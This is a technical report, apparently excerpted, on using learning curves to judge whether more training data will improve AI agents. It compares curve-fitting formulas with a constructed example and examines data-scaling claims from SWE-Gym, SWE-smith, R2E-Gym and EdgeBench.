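# Using learning curves to judge whether more training data will improve an AI agent

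## Agents, training data and learning curves

A learning curve is a graph of a model's performance against the amount of data used to train it. Developers of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps such as repairing software or preparing a spreadsheet, use learning curves to decide whether to get more training data. Suppose a team has trained an agent on five thousand examples, and the agent now completes 40% of a set of test tasks. Another five thousand examples would take some weeks of work and money that the team could instead spend on a larger model or a better training method. Teams commonly estimate how much more data would help by retraining the agent on smaller portions of their existing data, plotting how the score rises as the portions grow, and extending the curve.

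### What an agent is and what it learns from

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which researchers call a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, runs the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back as text. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a deliberately plain scaffold that offered a file viewer, an editor, a command line and a command for submitting the finished work.

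The environment is the software or world in which the agent acts. For a coding agent it is typically a copy of a code repository, with everything installed that the code needs to run and a suite of tests. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, who train agents for office work, write the exchange between agent and environment at turn *t* as

$$o_t = \Omega(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, o_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, a_t)$$

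Here *s* is the state of the environment, such as the contents of all its files. The function Ω determines which part of that state the agent receives as an observation *o*. The agent's policy π, which is the language model, then picks an action *a* based on the instruction *I* and everything that has happened so far, and δ gives the new state. The loop repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a step limit. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the environment more broadly, as everything outside the agent, including users, other agents and the feedback on the agent's work.

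A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with every observation, thought and action in order. Developers often measure an agent's training data by the number of trajectories, which is a rough unit because trajectories vary widely in length. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the successful trajectories collected from coding tasks averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). In *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trajectories of professional office work averaged 57 turns and 136,000 tokens.

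### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, developers train an existing model further to imitate recorded attempts, usually from a stronger model called the teacher. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in real code repositories to create repair tasks, then had a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt 8,686 of them, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt. The teacher made 17,906 attempts and succeeded in 36%. They kept only the successes, with at most three per task because they had found that many copies of easily solved tasks made the trained model worse. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the remaining 5,016 trajectories raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from about 7% to 40.2%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, and an agent solves one if the tests that failed before its change now pass and no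 other test breaks. The success rate is the share of tasks solved, which coding papers call the resolve rate.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks instead of from recordings. It receives a reward for each result, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In *Agent-R²*, the reward is the share of points that a document or spreadsheet earns on a marking scheme, or zero if the agent delivers no file. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that almost always fails at the start generates almost nothing useful to learn from. Reinforcement learning also requires live environments throughout training, and these can take a lot of labour and computing to build. Setting up and checking the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time.

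Many developers use both methods in sequence, which makes "the amount of data" ambiguous. Pan, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their *Agent-R²* model on 3,000 tasks with recorded solutions, which raised its score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, from 32.4% to 45.3%. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 different tasks, for which the model produced its own attempts, and the score rose to 51.0%. The 4,000 tasks in total include both demonstrations to copy and exercises to practise on. Anyone who draws a learning curve for such an agent has to specify which kind of data is increasing.

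### How to build a learning curve

The formal definition comes from older research on machine learning. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve for a learning algorithm *A* as

$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\, R(A(S_n))$$

Here *S_n* is a training set of *n* examples drawn at random from a source *P*, *A(S_n)* is the model trained on it, and *R* is that model's expected error on new cases. The average is over all possible random draws of *S_n*. Agent developers usually plot success rather than error, so their curves rise with more data instead of falling like the textbook curve.

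Nobody can train on every possible training set, so in practice a developer estimates the curve at a handful of sizes. With a collection like the 5,016 trajectories of Yang and colleagues, the procedure would go like this:

1. Set aside the test tasks, and make sure that the training data contain neither these tasks nor close relatives of them. (Yang and colleagues left out all twelve repositories from which SWE-bench takes its tasks.)
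2. Shuffle the training examples and cut nested subsets: the first 627 trajectories (12.5%), the first 1,254 (25%), the first 2,508 (50%) and all 5,016.
3. Train one model on each subset, always starting from the same base model and using the same method.
4. Run all four models on the same test tasks, in the same scaffold, and record each success rate.
5. Plot the success rates against the number of trajectories, usually on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the data takes up the same width.

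Because the subsets are nested, the set of 1,254 trajectories contains the whole set of 627, and a gap between the two scores reflects the added trajectories and the luck of the training and test runs. Two unrelated subsets could also differ because one happened to contain better examples. If every model makes the same number of passes over its data, the four runs together process 1.875 times as much data as the full run alone, so the three extra points take less compute than a second full run. Repeating the runs adds to the total. Shen and colleagues average every result over three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, because the scores of coding agents vary so much from run to run.

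How the subsets are chosen also determines what the curve measures. Pan and colleagues divided their 491 SWE-Gym trajectories in three ways, training on 25%, 50% and 100% each time. In the first, they dropped trajectories at random. In the second, they kept one trajectory per task and varied the number of tasks. In the third, they added whole repositories in alphabetical order. All three curves plot results against the amount of data, but a team that plans to collect more attempts at its existing tasks needs the first, while a team that plans to add new repositories needs the third.

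Halving the data in this way predates agents built on language models. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) trained agents to follow instructions in a simulated world, using all 548,000 recorded episodes, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of them. Performance rose smoothly with the amount of data. Recent curves cover wider ranges. Zeng and colleagues, for example, trained the same base model on nested subsets of 2,000 to 110,000 tasks.

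Most of these graphs leave out the base model's score before any of the new training, which belongs at zero examples. A logarithmic axis cannot show that point because zero has no logarithm. A developer can draw the base model's score as a separate horizontal line, or give it its own row in a table, as in the *Agent-R²* work. Zeng and colleagues use a square-root axis instead, which can include zero. Their main model gained 686 points of Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons of finished work, between the base model and 110,000 tasks. The first 5,000 tasks accounted for 447 of those points, so a graph that started at 5,000 tasks would leave out most of that gain.

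### Training curves and scaling laws

Two other kinds of graph look much like a learning curve, and people often use the same name for them.

A training curve plots one model's performance during a single training run against the number of steps or passes over the data. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish it from a learning curve by writing performance as a function of both the number of examples *s* and the training time *t*. A training curve holds *s* fixed while *t* grows, so the model goes over the same examples repeatedly. In a learning curve, *s* grows, and each point is the end of a separate training run. A flat training curve therefore shows that further passes over the present data no longer help, but not whether new data would. Viering and Loog warn, however, that the number of training steps can depend on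 the size of the training set. With a fixed number of passes, the model trained on 5,016 trajectories takes about eight times as many steps as the model trained on 627.

In reinforcement learning the confusion is worse, because researchers there have long used "learning curve" for an agent's performance over time in its environment, which is a training curve in the sense used here. Mohr and van Rijn's survey covers only supervised learning and leaves such curves out. The model also produces fresh trajectories at every step, so longer training brings more data unless an experiment separates the two. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates them by varying the number of distinct tasks over a 32-fold range while giving every model the same 1,000 updates and close to the same total amount of practice. It does the same for the number of distinct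 environments. Controls like these are needed to produce a true learning curve for reinforcement learning.

Scaling laws for pretraining are also related to learning curves for agents. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict very large amounts of general text. The best-known laws, from Kaplan and colleagues and from Hoffmann and colleagues, relate the model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Developers use them to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. An agent's learning curve, by contrast, is measured with a model of fixed size. Viering and Loog note that Kaplan and colleagues found their regular pattern only when model size and computation grew along with the data, and that the pattern disappeared when either was too small. The success of pretraining laws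 is thus weak evidence that an agent's curve will keep rising, since the agent's developers add data without enlarging the model. The laws also measure data only by token count, an approach that He and colleagues argue does not carry over to agents, whose tasks, environments and trajectories come from different sources at different prices.

### Who uses the result

The most direct use of a learning curve is to guide decisions about buying data. Mohr and van Rijn list the questions it can help answer: whether more data can improve the result at all, how good the result could become with unlimited data, how much a fixed purchase would add, how much data a given target requires, and which amount best balances performance against cost. Answering the last question requires prices as well as scores. Shen and colleagues put the cost of one SWE-smith trajectory at about $0.52, including writing the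 task, so doubling a set of 5,016 costs about $2,600 and doubling it again costs about $5,200. If each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, each point costs twice as much as it did one doubling earlier.

Researchers also use learning curves to argue that their own dataset or method can still bring further gains. Pan and colleagues reported "no signs of saturation at 491 trajectories" and concluded that performance was limited by the money for sampling trajectories, not by the number of tasks in SWE-Gym. *SWE-Dev* (2025), on training coding agents with more data, describes a linear rise without saturation "within the explored range". Shen and colleagues write that their strongest agent "does not appear to have saturated yet". Saturation has a stricter meaning in the literature on learning curves. Mohr and van Rijn define it as the dataset size beyond which performance stays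 within some very small distance of its final level. A curve that is still rising at its last point shows that the largest dataset in the experiment is smaller than that size, but not how much smaller.

Learning curves can also help developers plan how much data to commission. Zeng and colleagues found that their larger models had made most of their gains by 30,000 tasks, and they recommend matching the data budget to the model being trained. A developer who knows this before commissioning 110,000 tasks can order fewer, or order them in instalments and redraw the curve after each.

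Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, formalised the problem of deciding how much data to collect, using image recognition as their test case. A team has an initial dataset, a target score and a limited number of rounds in which to collect more data. It trains on nested subsets, fits a formula to the scores, uses the formula to estimate the smallest amount of data that should reach the target, and collects that amount. If the score falls short, the team refits the formula and collects more. Overestimating wastes money on collection and labelling, while underestimating causes delay and requires another round. In one example, the target was 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which takes 900,000 images to reach. They fitted four formulas to scores from up to 600,000 images, and each predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within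 1 to 6 percentage points. The same formulas missed the number of images needed by between 120,000 and 310,000. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the estimated number of images, so the choice of formula strongly affects how much data a team orders.

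## The logarithmic axis and the formulas fitted to it

Agent developers face the same choice of formula as Lucas and colleagues, and many make it without noticing when they choose a graph's axes. When the points look straight on a logarithmic axis, developers may be tempted to extend the line, which means adopting the formula it represents.

### Why the data axis is logarithmic

In a constructed example, a team trains three agents on 125, 250 and 500 trajectories. The agents complete 10%, 15% and 20% of the test tasks, respectively.

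On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal additions of data, and these points form a curve that flattens. The first five-point gain takes 125 extra trajectories, the next takes 250, and, if the pattern holds, the one after that takes 500. Extended to several thousand trajectories, the curve climbs steeply at the left and looks nearly flat at the right, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent has stopped improving. On a logarithmic axis, the sizes 125, 250 and 500 are evenly spaced, and the three points lie exactly on a straight line.

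The slope of that line is the gain per doubling, here five percentage points. The same slope is 16.6 points per tenfold increase in data if the logarithm is base 10, or 7.2 points per unit of the natural logarithm. Slopes from different papers must be in the same base before they can be compared.

A straight line on this axis means diminishing returns. If each doubling adds *b* points, one further point requires multiplying the data by 2^(1/*b*). For *b* = 5 that factor is 1.149, so each further point requires about 15% more data. That is about 74 more trajectories at 500, and about 9,500 more at 64,000. When a paper such as *SWE-Dev* reports a linear rise, the rise is linear in the logarithm of the data.

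Viering and Loog recommend considering a logarithmic axis because a linear one can hide small but real gains, and because small departures from a straight line are easier to see than small departures from a curve. A linear axis can also squeeze small training sets together. If it started at zero, the smallest training set of Zeng and colleagues would fall within the first 2% of its width.

### Semi-log and log-log plots

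A semi-log plot has a logarithmic data axis and shows the success rate on an ordinary scale. A straight line on it means that every doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points, so the line must eventually pass 100% success. A log-log plot has a logarithmic vertical axis too, which usually shows the error, the share of tasks the agent fails. A straight line there means that every doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the success rate approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

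A logarithmic curve and a power law are hard to tell apart at low success rates. In the constructed example, the error falls from 90% to 85% to 80%. On semi-log axes, these are two equal steps of five points. On log-log axes, they are relative drops of 5.6% and 5.9%, and the line looks just as straight because the whole fall from 90% to 80% covers only a twentieth of the distance of a tenfold change. Agents often start with error rates of 80% or 90%, so almost any slowly rising success curve will look straight on a log-log plot of the errors.

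Some papers put the success rate itself on a logarithmic vertical axis, which gives a third kind of straight line. *SWE-Dev* reports that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the data size and also follows a nearly linear trend "in log-log space". Its 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.0% of the test tasks after training on 574 trajectories and 22.8% after training on 16,639, or 4.86 doublings later. If the curve is straight on semi-log axes, those endpoints give a gain of 2.0 points per doubling. If it is straight on log-log axes, each doubling multiplies the success rate by 1.12. Halfway between the endpoints on the logarithmic data axis, at about 3,090 trajectories, the two lines differ by less than a point (17.9% for semi-log and 17.2% for log-log). At eight times the largest dataset, they give 28.9% and 32.3% respectively.

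The term "log-linear" can refer to a straight line on either a semi-log or a log-log plot. In this report, a log-linear fit is a straight line of success rate against the logarithm of the data. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) object that a log-linear relation between error and data holds only if the error would fall to zero with unlimited data, which is the condition for a straight line on log-log axes.

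### The log-linear fit

The simplest formula has two parameters:

$$S(n) = a + b\,\log_2 n$$

*S* is the success rate in percent, *n* the amount of data and *b* the gain per doubling. The constant *a* is the value of the line at a single trajectory and rarely means anything on its own. In the constructed example, *b* is 5 and *a* is −24.8. A developer can fit the line by ordinary least squares, which picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points.

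Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) made a well-known claim that performance follows such a line. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, they trained on up to 300 million images and concluded that performance on vision tasks increases logarithmically with the volume of data. Viering and Loog doubt this because scores of this kind have an upper limit, so a formula that rises without limit must fail at some point. In the constructed example, the line reaches 100% at about 33 million trajectories and would have to bend well before that.

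The formula also fails for small datasets. The line crosses zero at about 31 trajectories and falls without limit as *n* approaches zero, but the base model has a definite score with no new data. Lucas and colleagues add a constant inside the logarithm, log(*n* + θ), which gives a finite value at zero but adds a third parameter to estimate.

Despite these defects, the log-linear fit can still be useful between 125 and 500 trajectories, and for about one doubling beyond that, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range.

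### The power law with a floor

The formula with the longest history in machine learning describes the error, *E* = 100 − *S*:

$$E(n) = \alpha + \eta\, n^{-\gamma}$$

The floor α is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, so the ceiling on the success rate is 100 − α. The term η*n*^(−γ) is the reducible error, the part that more data can remove. The constant η sets its size, and the exponent γ determines how quickly it shrinks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−γ). With γ = 0.5 that factor is 0.71, and halving the reducible error takes four times the data. With γ = 0.1 the factor is 0.93, and halving takes 1,024 times the data.

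Each gain per doubling is therefore 2^(−γ) times the one before, so a power law always flattens on a semi-log plot, though only slightly when the exponent is small. The constructed data show no flattening, since both gains are five points. If a developer fits all three parameters to these data, the exponent drifts towards zero and the floor towards minus infinity, and the formula approaches the log-linear line. Requiring the floor to be non-negative stops this drift but leaves the floor at zero, which assumes that the agent could eventually solve every task.

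Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed the formula as a way to avoid training weak models on a full database. They also measured the error on the training data, which rises towards the same floor that the test error falls towards. If the two approach the floor at the same rate, their sum stays at twice the floor, and their difference is a straight line on log-log axes whose slope gives the exponent. From three measurements on a network for recognising handwritten digits, they forecast its error after training on 60,000 images. The forecast was less than half the error of an older network, so they did the full training run, and the result was close to the forecast. To use this method, an agent developer would have to run each trained agent on its training tasks as well as on the test tasks. That takes more evaluation but gives some direct evidence about the floor,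 which test scores alone seldom provide.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested the power law on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets that roughly doubled in size over two to three orders of magnitude and searched for the best model at each size. The exponents mostly fell between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but left its steepness unchanged.

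Their sketch of a full learning curve has three regions. With very little data, the model does no better than guessing. With more data, the error follows a power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. Finally, the error flattens at a floor, which includes errors that no model could avoid and errors caused by faults such as mislabelled examples. None of their real applications reached this floor when they let the model grow with the data.

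The translation experiment is the closer comparison for agents, because their curves hold the model size fixed. Two models of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, followed a power law with a floor and had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When Hestness and colleagues took the best model size for each amount of data, the straight region was longer and the exponent was only 0.128. An exponent from a study that enlarged the model along with the data is therefore a poor guide to an agent of fixed size. The exponent also depends on the metric. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of the first five guesses could be right.

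He et al. have since fitted power laws to agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a separate exponent for each kind of data. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the exponents were 0.36 for environments, 0.23 for tasks and 0.09 for trajectories.

The formula is linear in α and η once the exponent is fixed, so Hoiem and colleagues try every exponent from 0.01 to 0.99, solve for α and η by least squares each time, and keep the exponent with the best fit. A small penalty pulls the exponent towards 0.5. They also give each data size the same total weight, adjusted for how much scores vary at that size, regardless of how many models they trained there.

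In the same study, Hoiem and colleagues drew four noisy measurements, fitted the formula, and repeated this 100 times. The fitted error at the largest dataset and the local steepness of the curve were stable across repetitions, but the floor varied widely. They recommend reporting the two stable quantities instead of α, η and γ. Unfortunately, the floor is what a team most wants to know when it asks how good its agent could ever become.

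### The log-sigmoid

The third formula is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic data axis:

$$S(n) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (n_{\text{mid}}/n)^{\beta}}$$

*S*max is the ceiling, and *n*mid is the amount of data at which the agent reaches half of it. The exponent β controls how concentrated the rise is around that point. The ratio *S*/(*S*max − *S*) is what the agent has achieved divided by what it has left to achieve, and each doubling of the data multiplies it by 2^β. Plotting the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of *n* gives a straight line with slope β, so a developer who fixes the ceiling in advance can fit the other two parameters with ordinary least squares.

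The log-sigmoid differs from the other two formulas mainly in its gain per doubling, which grows at first, peaks at *n*mid at roughly 0.17 × *S*max × β points, and then shrinks. The gain is constant in a log-linear fit and always shrinks in a power law. Close to the peak, the curve is nearly straight on semi-log axes, so three or four points from that stretch will look log-linear. A straight line drawn through points well below *n*mid will underestimate what more data can do, and one drawn through points just around *n*mid will overestimate it.

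Well above *n*mid the log-sigmoid is almost the same as a power law with a floor, with β in the role of γ. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, write both shapes as one formula:

$$\frac{E - E_\infty}{(E_0 - E)^{k}} = c\,n^{-\gamma}$$

*E*∞ is the floor and *E*₀ is the error of random guessing. Setting *k* to 0 gives the power law with a floor, and setting it to 1 gives an S-shaped curve. The *E*₀ term is useful for agents because the plain log-sigmoid starts from zero success, while base models often start above zero. Yang and colleagues' base model, for example, started at about 7% success. For such a model, it is natural to set *E*₀ to the base model's own error.

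### Solving for the data needed

To find how much data a target requires, a developer turns the fitted formula around. For a target success rate *S*\* and a target error *E*\* = 100 − *S*\*, the three formulas give

$$n^* = 2^{(S^*-a)/b}$$

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\eta}{E^*-\alpha}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

$$n^* = n_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{S^*}{S_{\max}-S^*}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The log-linear formula gives an amount of data for any target, even an impossible one such as 110%. The other two formulas have no solution for a target at or above the ceiling, and the amount of data they give grows without limit as the target approaches the ceiling.

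All three put the fitted slope in an exponent, so the estimate of how much data is needed is very sensitive to it. Suppose an agent scores 20% with 500 trajectories and the target is 40%. At five points per doubling, the team needs four doublings, or 8,000 trajectories. At four points per doubling, it needs five doublings, or 16,000 trajectories, so a one-point difference in the slope doubles the estimate.

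### One set of points, four forecasts

The constructed example shows how much the choice of formula matters. The task is to forecast success at 64,000 trajectories, nine doublings above 125 and seven above the largest dataset. Each fit below is a least-squares line on the scale where its formula becomes a straight line.

1. Log-linear. Success rises five points per doubling and starts from 10% at 125 trajectories, so the forecast is 10 + 9 × 5 = 55%.
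2. Power law with no floor (α = 0). The natural logarithms of the errors 90, 85 and 80 are 4.500, 4.443 and 4.382. The best line through them falls by 0.0589 per doubling, which gives γ = 0.0589/0.693 = 0.085, and it passes through an error of 84.9% at 250 trajectories. Eight doublings later the error is 84.9 × e^(−8 × 0.0589) = 53.0%, so the forecast is 47%.
3. Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%. The odds *S*/(100 − *S*) are 0.111, 0.176 and 0.250. The best line through their logarithms multiplies the odds by 1.5 per doubling, so β = 0.585, and gives odds of 0.170 at 250 trajectories. Eight doublings later the odds are 0.170 × 1.5⁸ = 4.35, so the forecast is 4.35/5.35 = 81%.
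4. Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 40%. The ratios *S*/(40 − *S*) are 0.333, 0.6 and 1. The best line multiplies them by 1.73 per doubling (β = 0.79) and gives 0.585 at 250 trajectories. Eight doublings later the ratio is 0.585 × 1.73⁸ = 47.4, so the forecast is 40 × 47.4/48.4 = 39%.

| Fitted formula | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 64,000 | Trajectories for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
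| Measured (constructed) | 10% | 15% | 20% | | | | |
| Log-linear | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 25 | 35 | 55 | 8,000 |
| Power law, no floor | 9.9 | 15.1 | 20.0 | 25 | 33 | 47 | 14,900 |
| Log-sigmoid, ceiling 100% | 10.2 | 14.5 | 20.3 | 28 | 46 | 81 | 2,600 |
| Log-sigmoid, ceiling 40% | 10.1 | 14.8 | 20.1 | 25 | 34 | 39 | never |

Every formula passes within half a percentage point of every measurement. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is two or three tasks, and chance alone can change the score of a single evaluation by more than that. The measurements therefore give no reason to prefer one formula to another, but the forecasts at 64,000 trajectories range from 39% to 81%. Depending on the formula, the team with a target of 40% may need as few as 2,600 trajectories or may never reach its target.

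Fitting the ceiling, instead of assuming a value for it, does not solve the problem. A log-sigmoid with three free parameters passes through the three points exactly, with a ceiling of 30%, a midpoint of 250 trajectories and β = 1. This curve implies that the agent has already reached two thirds of its ceiling, and it forecasts just under 30% at 64,000 trajectories. The log-linear line also fits the points exactly, but it forecasts 55%.

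One more doubling would do little to show which formula is right, because at 1,000 trajectories the four forecasts lie within about three points of one another. At 4,000, the log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% predicts 46%, but the other three still lie between 33% and 35%, and two of those three differ by 16 points at 64,000. Telling a straight line from a curve that is about to flatten requires measurements close to where it flattens.

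### Evidence about which formula is right

Similar ambiguity turns up in real data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on subsets of a very large photograph collection and fitted its error with power laws that include a floor. Five curves with exponents from about 0.24 to 0.40 overlapped closely on the measured points, which went up to 500 million training examples. The curve with exponent 0.24 fitted those points best, but the curve with exponent 0.40 gave the most accurate forecasts at one to two billion examples. A steeper curve with a higher floor can look identical to a shallower one with a lower floor over the measured range. In the constructed example, raising the assumed floor from zero to 60% error lifts the fitted exponent from 0.085 to 0.29 and still keeps the curve within half a point of the data, but it lowers the forecast success rate at 64,000 trajectories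 from 47% to 35%.

Viering and Loog conclude that no universal formula for learning curves exists. In the studies they review, the power law with a floor most often fits best. But one study of several learning methods on four datasets found that the plain logarithm fitted best, and another, which trained decision trees on 121 datasets, found an exponential formula best on 64 of them and the power law with a floor best on 13. Viering and Loog advise trying several formulas and judging them on points held back from the fitting, since a formula can overfit a learning curve just as a model can overfit its training data.

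*EdgeBench* (2026), published in July by ByteDance's research group Seed, tests modern agents on 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific analysis and formal mathematics. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over, and the researchers tracked the best score each run had reached so far. They averaged the scores over all tasks and fitted several formulas to the averages, including averages from longer runs of 28 and 72 hours on fewer tasks. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.717 for the log-linear fit.

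The horizontal axis in *EdgeBench* is the time an agent has spent working on a task, not the amount of training data. The models do not train during these runs. An agent improves by trying things, receiving feedback and keeping its notes and files. Its best score so far can never fall, whereas a model trained on more data can turn out worse than one trained on less. The finding that agent scores can follow an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis is therefore only an analogy for learning curves. *EdgeBench* also cites earlier work that found the same shape for benchmark scores as pretraining grew, which is somewhat closer to adding training data.

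Part of the log-sigmoid's advantage comes from having three parameters, where the log-linear fit has two. Three other S-shaped formulas, also with three parameters each, had errors almost as low, from 0.398 to 0.404. So the data in *EdgeBench* support a flattening curve more than a straight line, but they don't show which flattening curve is right. Even the log-linear fit was off by less than one point, which would be too small to see on a learning curve with four noisy measurements.

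A straight line on a logarithmic axis can fit one agent's scores and not another's. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight, so its gain per doubling fell from 6.7 points to 4.1. A line through the first two scores would have forecast 52.4 at eight hours. GLM-5.1 scored 26.0, 30.4 and 34.9 at the same times, gaining 4.4 points and then 4.5, so the same method would have been off by only 0.1 points.

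*EdgeBench* also offers a reason for the shape. It treats a task as a network of small parts, where each solved part makes its neighbours easier to solve. Progress is slow at first because little is solved, fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end because little is left. If *x* is the share of the attainable score already reached, this gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

and the solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid. The argument needs many tasks with similar midpoints and speeds. Single tasks in the benchmark showed long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the smooth curve appeared only in the average. The researchers expect the formula to fail where one hard step blocks the rest of a task or where midpoints are widely spread. They also warn against reading the fitted ceiling as an absolute limit, since it describes only the range of times they fitted.

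## The argument from a rising curve to a shortage of data

A fitted curve forecasts a test score. A team that buys data because of that forecast relies on further assumptions, which papers on coding agents rarely state. The full argument has five premises.

1. The points measure the true effect of data. An agent trained on 5,000 trajectories beats one trained on 2,500 because it learned from more trajectories, and neither chance nor some other difference between the runs explains the gap.
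2. The curve keeps its shape beyond the last point. If the last doubling added four points, the next will add about as many, or as many as the fitted formula gives.
3. The new data will be like the old. The next 5,000 trajectories will cover the same kinds of task, come from an equally good teacher and pass the same checks.
4. The test measures the ability that the team wants. An agent with a higher success rate on the benchmark will also do better on its users' own work.
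5. Nothing else offers more for the same cost. The money and weeks that the data would take could not buy a larger gain through a different base model, a better training method or better software around the model.

If all five hold, more data is what the agent needs.

People draw two conclusions from this argument and can easily move from one to the other without noticing. The weak conclusion, that more data will help somewhat, holds even if the premises are off by a good deal. The score still rises if the next doubling of the data adds two points instead of four, or if the new trajectories are a little worse than the old ones. If the claim is only about the benchmark score, it does not need the premise about what the test measures.

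The strong conclusion is that data is the bottleneck, meaning that, for the same cost, adding data improves the agent more than changing anything else. A learning curve alone cannot support this, because it measures only the effect of adding data. Every point on the curve uses the same base model, training method and scaffold, so the curve cannot show what would happen if the team changed them.

Whether data is the bottleneck depends on how much other changes would improve the agent for the same money, as well as on how steep the curve is. Suppose an agent gains four points each time its training data doubles, and the next doubling costs $2,600 in trajectories. If a change to the training recipe costs $1,000 and adds five points, data is not the bottleneck, even if the gain per doubling has stayed constant. Data could still be the bottleneck on a nearly flat curve if every alternative adds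 even less for the money.

### SWE-Gym and its 491 trajectories

Several research groups made some version of this argument between late 2024 and early 2026. They all tested on SWE-bench Verified and fine-tuned the same open 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each group found that the model solved between 6% and 7% of the tasks before fine-tuning, so their baselines, at least, were nearly the same.

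Pan and colleagues published the SWE-Gym results in December 2024. Their 491 successful trajectories came from two teachers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were hard to collect, with GPT-4o succeeding in 299 of 4,876 attempts on the full set of tasks. Fine-tuning on the 491 trajectories raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% (±1.3) to 20.6% (±2.1).

That jump of 13.6 points starts from zero data, so it is not a gain per doubling. Part of it probably came from the model learning to operate the scaffold. The 14-billion-parameter version submitted no edit on 44.9% of tasks before training and 14.5% afterwards. The larger model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of tasks before training and 23.8% afterwards. Once an agent has learned to submit an edit, it cannot gain much more from that skill, so the first few hundred trajectories may help more than later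 ones.

The success rate rose at each step of the three-point learning curve, most clearly for the largest model. Pan and colleagues divided the data by trajectory, by task and by repository, and the three methods gave roughly the same scores where their curves overlapped. Keeping one trajectory per task left 294 trajectories, with smaller subsets of 73 and 147. Training on the full set of 491 trajectories gave the highest score, which they attributed to its size. At 73 trajectories, the subset made up of whole repositories gave the best score, although it covered only four repositories and 53 of its trajectories came from one of them.

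Pan and colleagues used these results to claim that the budget for sampling attempts, not the supply of tasks, limited performance. They were therefore drawing the weak conclusion and recommending which kind of data to collect. The evidence for the recommendation is thin. Each score had a margin of about two points, so new tasks could have been two or three points better than repeated attempts without the experiment detecting it. The 491 trajectories also covered only 12% of the 2,438 tasks, so the experiment could not show what happens once a team has solved the easier tasks many times. The source of the extra attempts matters as well. When Pan and colleagues added 868 trajectories that their own fine-tuned model had produced, its score on a smaller benchmark fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

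### Longer curves in 2025

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extended the learning curve to larger training sets. The researchers built training tasks from recorded changes in code repositories, used a language model to write the bug reports, and collected 3,321 successful trajectories on 2,048 tasks from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified. They found diminishing returns as they increased the training set from 100 to 3,200 trajectories. The 14-billion-parameter model began to level off at about 800, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at 3,200, which they attributed to its greater capacity.

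With the same data, a team that had drawn the curve only for the smaller model would have concluded that more trajectories were nearly useless, while a team that had drawn it only for the larger one would have concluded the opposite. Whether a given amount of data is enough therefore depends on the model.

A comparison by Yang and colleagues helps to estimate the slope for the larger model. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 500 SWE-smith trajectories and reached 28.2%, which they report as 0.7 points above R2E-Gym with the same number of trajectories. R2E-Gym therefore scored about 27.5% with 500 trajectories, and its rise to 34.4% with 3,321 was about 2.5 points per doubling of the data.

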